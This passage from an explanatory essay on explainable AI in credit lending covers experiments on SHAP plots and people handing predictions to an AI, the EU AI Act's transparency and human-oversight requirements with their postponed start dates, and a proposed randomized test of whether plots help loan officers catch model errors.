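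The lender can't give officers prompt feedback on new loans, because outcomes take up to twelve months. It could train them on old applications instead. An officer would read an application with its score and plot, make a decision, and then learn whether the borrower had repaid. Officers can learn little from one outcome, since even if the scores are well calibrated, about 73 out of 100 applicants with a score of 0.27 will repay. Patterns over many cases are more useful. If the model is wrong for 25% of the applicants in some group, an officer who reviews 20 of them will see about five mistakes, compared with one or two at the usual error rate of 7%.

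### Knowing when to leave a decision to the model

Explanations can also improve decisions without improving people's understanding of the model. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, one with 149 German estate agents who predicted apartment prices and one with 200 finance and insurance professionals who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants either made the prediction themselves or handed it to an AI, and they saw the AI's predictions only at the end.

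Before starting, a random half of the participants saw SHAP dependence plots of how the AI generally used each input, along with three examples. They judged their own ability more accurately, handed more cases to the AI, and chose better which ones to hand over. They did not understand the AI better than the other participants. The benefit appeared mainly when the plots showed the AI using inputs differently from the participants, which made overconfident people doubt themselves.

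This supports giving the lender's officers a general account of the model when they are trained. It doesn't show that a plot beside each application would help them catch mistakes, because the participants decided whether to use a prediction without seeing it first. The effect could also do harm if the model is bad, since an officer with sound judgement might start to doubt it after seeing that the model reaches its predictions differently.

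### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to interpret the output of high-risk AI systems. Credit assessment counts as high-risk, so the lender's loan model would probably fall under these rules if it scored applicants in the EU.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must state its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could change that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't prescribe Shapley values, heatmaps or any other method.

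Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them for systems such as those used for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish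 Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The experiments suggest that supplying an explanation will often not achieve what the Act intends. Many trained data scientists misread the scores on common plots, so an officer given a plot may not interpret the output correctly. Even correct interpretation may not be enough, because Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial were free to disregard the biased model, but their accuracy still fell.

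Some of the Act's less prominent requirements may help more. If the instructions state that a model is wrong for 13% of retired applicants and 5.5% of salaried ones, an officer knows which predictions to check without interpreting a plot. However, none of these experiments tested whether such a statement helps, or whether reminding people of automation bias reduces it.

The lender can use old applications with known outcomes to test whether plots help its officers catch the model's mistakes. It would randomly assign officers to see predictions with or without plots, then compare how often each group accepts wrong ones. If officers accept 70% of wrong predictions without plots, the lender would need about 350 judgements of wrong predictions per group to reliably detect a fall to 60%. Fifty officers per group could each judge seven, mixed in with right ones. The lender would need somewhat more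 in practice, because judgements by the same officer tend to be alike. It should also count how many right predictions each group rejects, in case the plots only make officers more suspicious of every prediction.
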